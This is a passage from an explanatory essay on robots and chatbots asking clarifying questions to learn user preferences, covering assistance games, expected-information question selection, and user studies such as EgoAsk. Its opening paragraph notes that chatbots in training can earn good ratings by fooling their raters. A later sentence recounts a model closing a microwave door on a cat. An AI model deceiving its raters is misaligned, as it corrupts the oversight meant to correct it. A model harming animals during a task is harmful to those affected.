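Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. The messages would be the actions, and the hidden weights would be a description of what the user wants. At present, a chatbot in training can earn a good rating by fooling the person who rates it. In an assistance game, its score would depend on whether it had met the user's goal, so it would have less to gain from deception and more from asking questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets up such a game for conversations. The game includes explicit penalties for making the user read a question, write an answer or receive the wrong help, and users can adjust them.

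Without something like this, models don't reliably ask questions when they are unsure. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three models that can read images to ask for clarification whenever they were unsure which object a speaker meant. Even in these simple games, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty and ask. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gave models ambiguous instructions about which piece to place. The models asked more often when they were less certain, and their questions nearly always named the piece that caused the confusion. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that the researchers couldn't show they asked at the right moments. Both are older than the GPT-6 model that closed a microwave door on a cat. That model also had the relevant knowledge and didn't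 use it.

### Choosing the question

A robot that has decided to ask must still choose what to ask. Many methods pick the question with the highest *expected information*, which is how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights:

$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\left[H(w \mid \text{answer})\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when the robot gives two possibilities equal probability, and 0 when the robot is certain.

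Suppose again that the weight on attachment is equally likely to be 0 or −10, and that the mother's answers follow the softmax rule with β = 1. Asking whether she prefers stew or toast provides 0 bits about attachment, however often the robot asks. Asking whether she would rather eat the cat or toast provides 0.93 bits, and the same question about one of the hens, to which the family has an attachment of 2, provides 0.86. The robot can learn nearly as much by asking about the hen, which is much less likely to cause offence, if the weight it learns from hens also applies to cats.

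The most informative question isn't always the most useful. If $p$ is 0.1, a truthful answer about the cat provides 0.47 bits but improves dinner by only 0.4 on average. If $p$ is 0.97, the answer provides only 0.19 bits but improves dinner by 2.9 on average, because it might prevent a disaster. Choosing questions by expected information suits a robot preparing for decisions it can't yet foresee. A robot that already knows what it has to decide should ask whatever would most improve that decision. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), designers of interactive software have long weighed the drawbacks of asking a question against its value in this way.

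Choosing questions by expected information can also lead the robot to ask about the wrong features if its starting beliefs are wrong, for instance because the person neglected a feature while teaching. The follow-up study by Merker and colleagues addresses this by using different starting beliefs for different features. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person attended to, treats every weight on a neglected feature as equally plausible, and assumes that features a language model classified as irrelevant have weights near zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the ordinary formula selects questions about them without any changes.

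In simulation, this improved the learned rewards over the standard method by an average of 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 31 per cent, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, results improved significantly with either the new starting beliefs or an explanation of what the robot was unsure about, and improved most with both.

### Teaching a robot about the things in a home

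People may not put up with a robot's questions, even informative ones. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they will, using questions about individual objects, such as who owns a cup. The user wears smart glasses, so the robot sees what they see. When someone sips from a cup, the robot might ask what they usually drink from it.

To find possible questions, EgoAsk looks up household tasks that involve the object and has a language model list the personal facts that could matter for each. For every fact, the model has to give two different possible answers and explain how each would change what the robot does. This is a rough version of the phone-call calculation, since a question whose answer changes nothing isn't worth asking. EgoAsk drops questions the user has already answered. It gives each of the rest two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to what the user is doing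 and one for usefulness, and multiplies them. The scores don't include a probability or a measure of how bad a mistake would be, so a question about a priceless cup gets no special priority.

Eighteen people each tidied three boxes of five objects in a simulated home. With one box they decided for themselves what to tell the robot, with another the robot asked questions after they had finished, and with the third it asked while they tidied. It could ask at most three questions about each object. Participants rated each round from 1 to 7, with higher figures meaning more of a burden:

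| Measure | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Having to recall what they did with the object | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Interruption | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Ranked this method first | 2 people | 5 people | 11 people |

Overall workload was about the same, but the robot's questions meant that people didn't have to guess what it needed to know. Questions during the task may have been more disruptive, but the evidence is weak because the difference across all three methods was not statistically significant. One participant used the laptop for work and study at home but didn't realise the robot would need to know this until it asked, and said they would not otherwise have mentioned such facts. Others wanted more control. When the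 robot said it had remembered an answer, one participant complained that they had no idea what it had remembered.

Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether the robot learned the right things. They also supplied the objects and asked participants to treat them as their own. People can easily invent an owner for a borrowed mug, but they can't have a real attachment to it, so the study provides little evidence about how well such questions would reveal that an object is an heirloom.

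### What asking can't fix

In the phone-call calculation, the mother always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time, then at a $p$ of 0.5 the call has no net benefit. Correct answers add 1.96 on average, wrong ones subtract 0.96, and making the call subtracts another 1. Even if she is clear about what she wants for her cat, she might mistakenly say yes if she is in a meeting when the robot asks whether it can use up what's in the kitchen. Wording affects people's answers, just as a cue to think about health changed which foods they accepted, and repeating a badly worded question will tend to produce the same wrong answer. The robot should therefore say plainly what it is going to do before it does anything irreversible.

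People also get tired of questions. At EgoAsk's limit of three questions per object, a home with 100 objects would produce 300. Comparing two options is physically much easier than guiding a robot arm by hand. Participants in a study by Merker and colleagues rated the physical demands of comparing options at 4 out of 100, while a different group in an earlier study rated those of guiding the arm at 32. But the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant, and it shrank from about 7 points to about 3 when the researchers left out physical effort.

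Because answering questions is a bother, even a robot with accurate beliefs will sometimes make a serious mistake without asking first. In the chipped cup example, the cup is an heirloom in one case in 200. In that case, asking prevents a loss of 20 and gives up shelf space worth 1, so asking is worth about 0.1 per cup on average. If the bother of a question counts as a loss of 1, the robot is right not to ask, even though it will throw away the father's cup if it is an heirloom. It would do better to ask one question about a whole shelf. With 20 cups, asking whether there is anything the father would hate to lose is worth 1.9. The robot could also put the cups in a box for a few months, which does little harm and gives him time to notice if one is missing.

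The hardest mistakes to prevent involve features that nobody has thought of. A formula for expected information covers only the features on the robot's list, because other features have no weights to be uncertain about. Merker and colleagues start from a supplied list, and EgoAsk's language model works from a catalogue of household tasks, which is unlikely to include grief for a mother. Milli and colleagues' proposed test for missing features can suggest that something is missing but can't identify it. Open questions help, because the father can mention his mother even if the robot has no feature for her. But people leave out what seems obvious to them, and being asked many questions may make them assume that the robot has covered everything. One EgoAsk participant wondered whether the things the robot hadn't asked about were unnecessary or just overlooked, and couldn't tell who was responsible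 for them.
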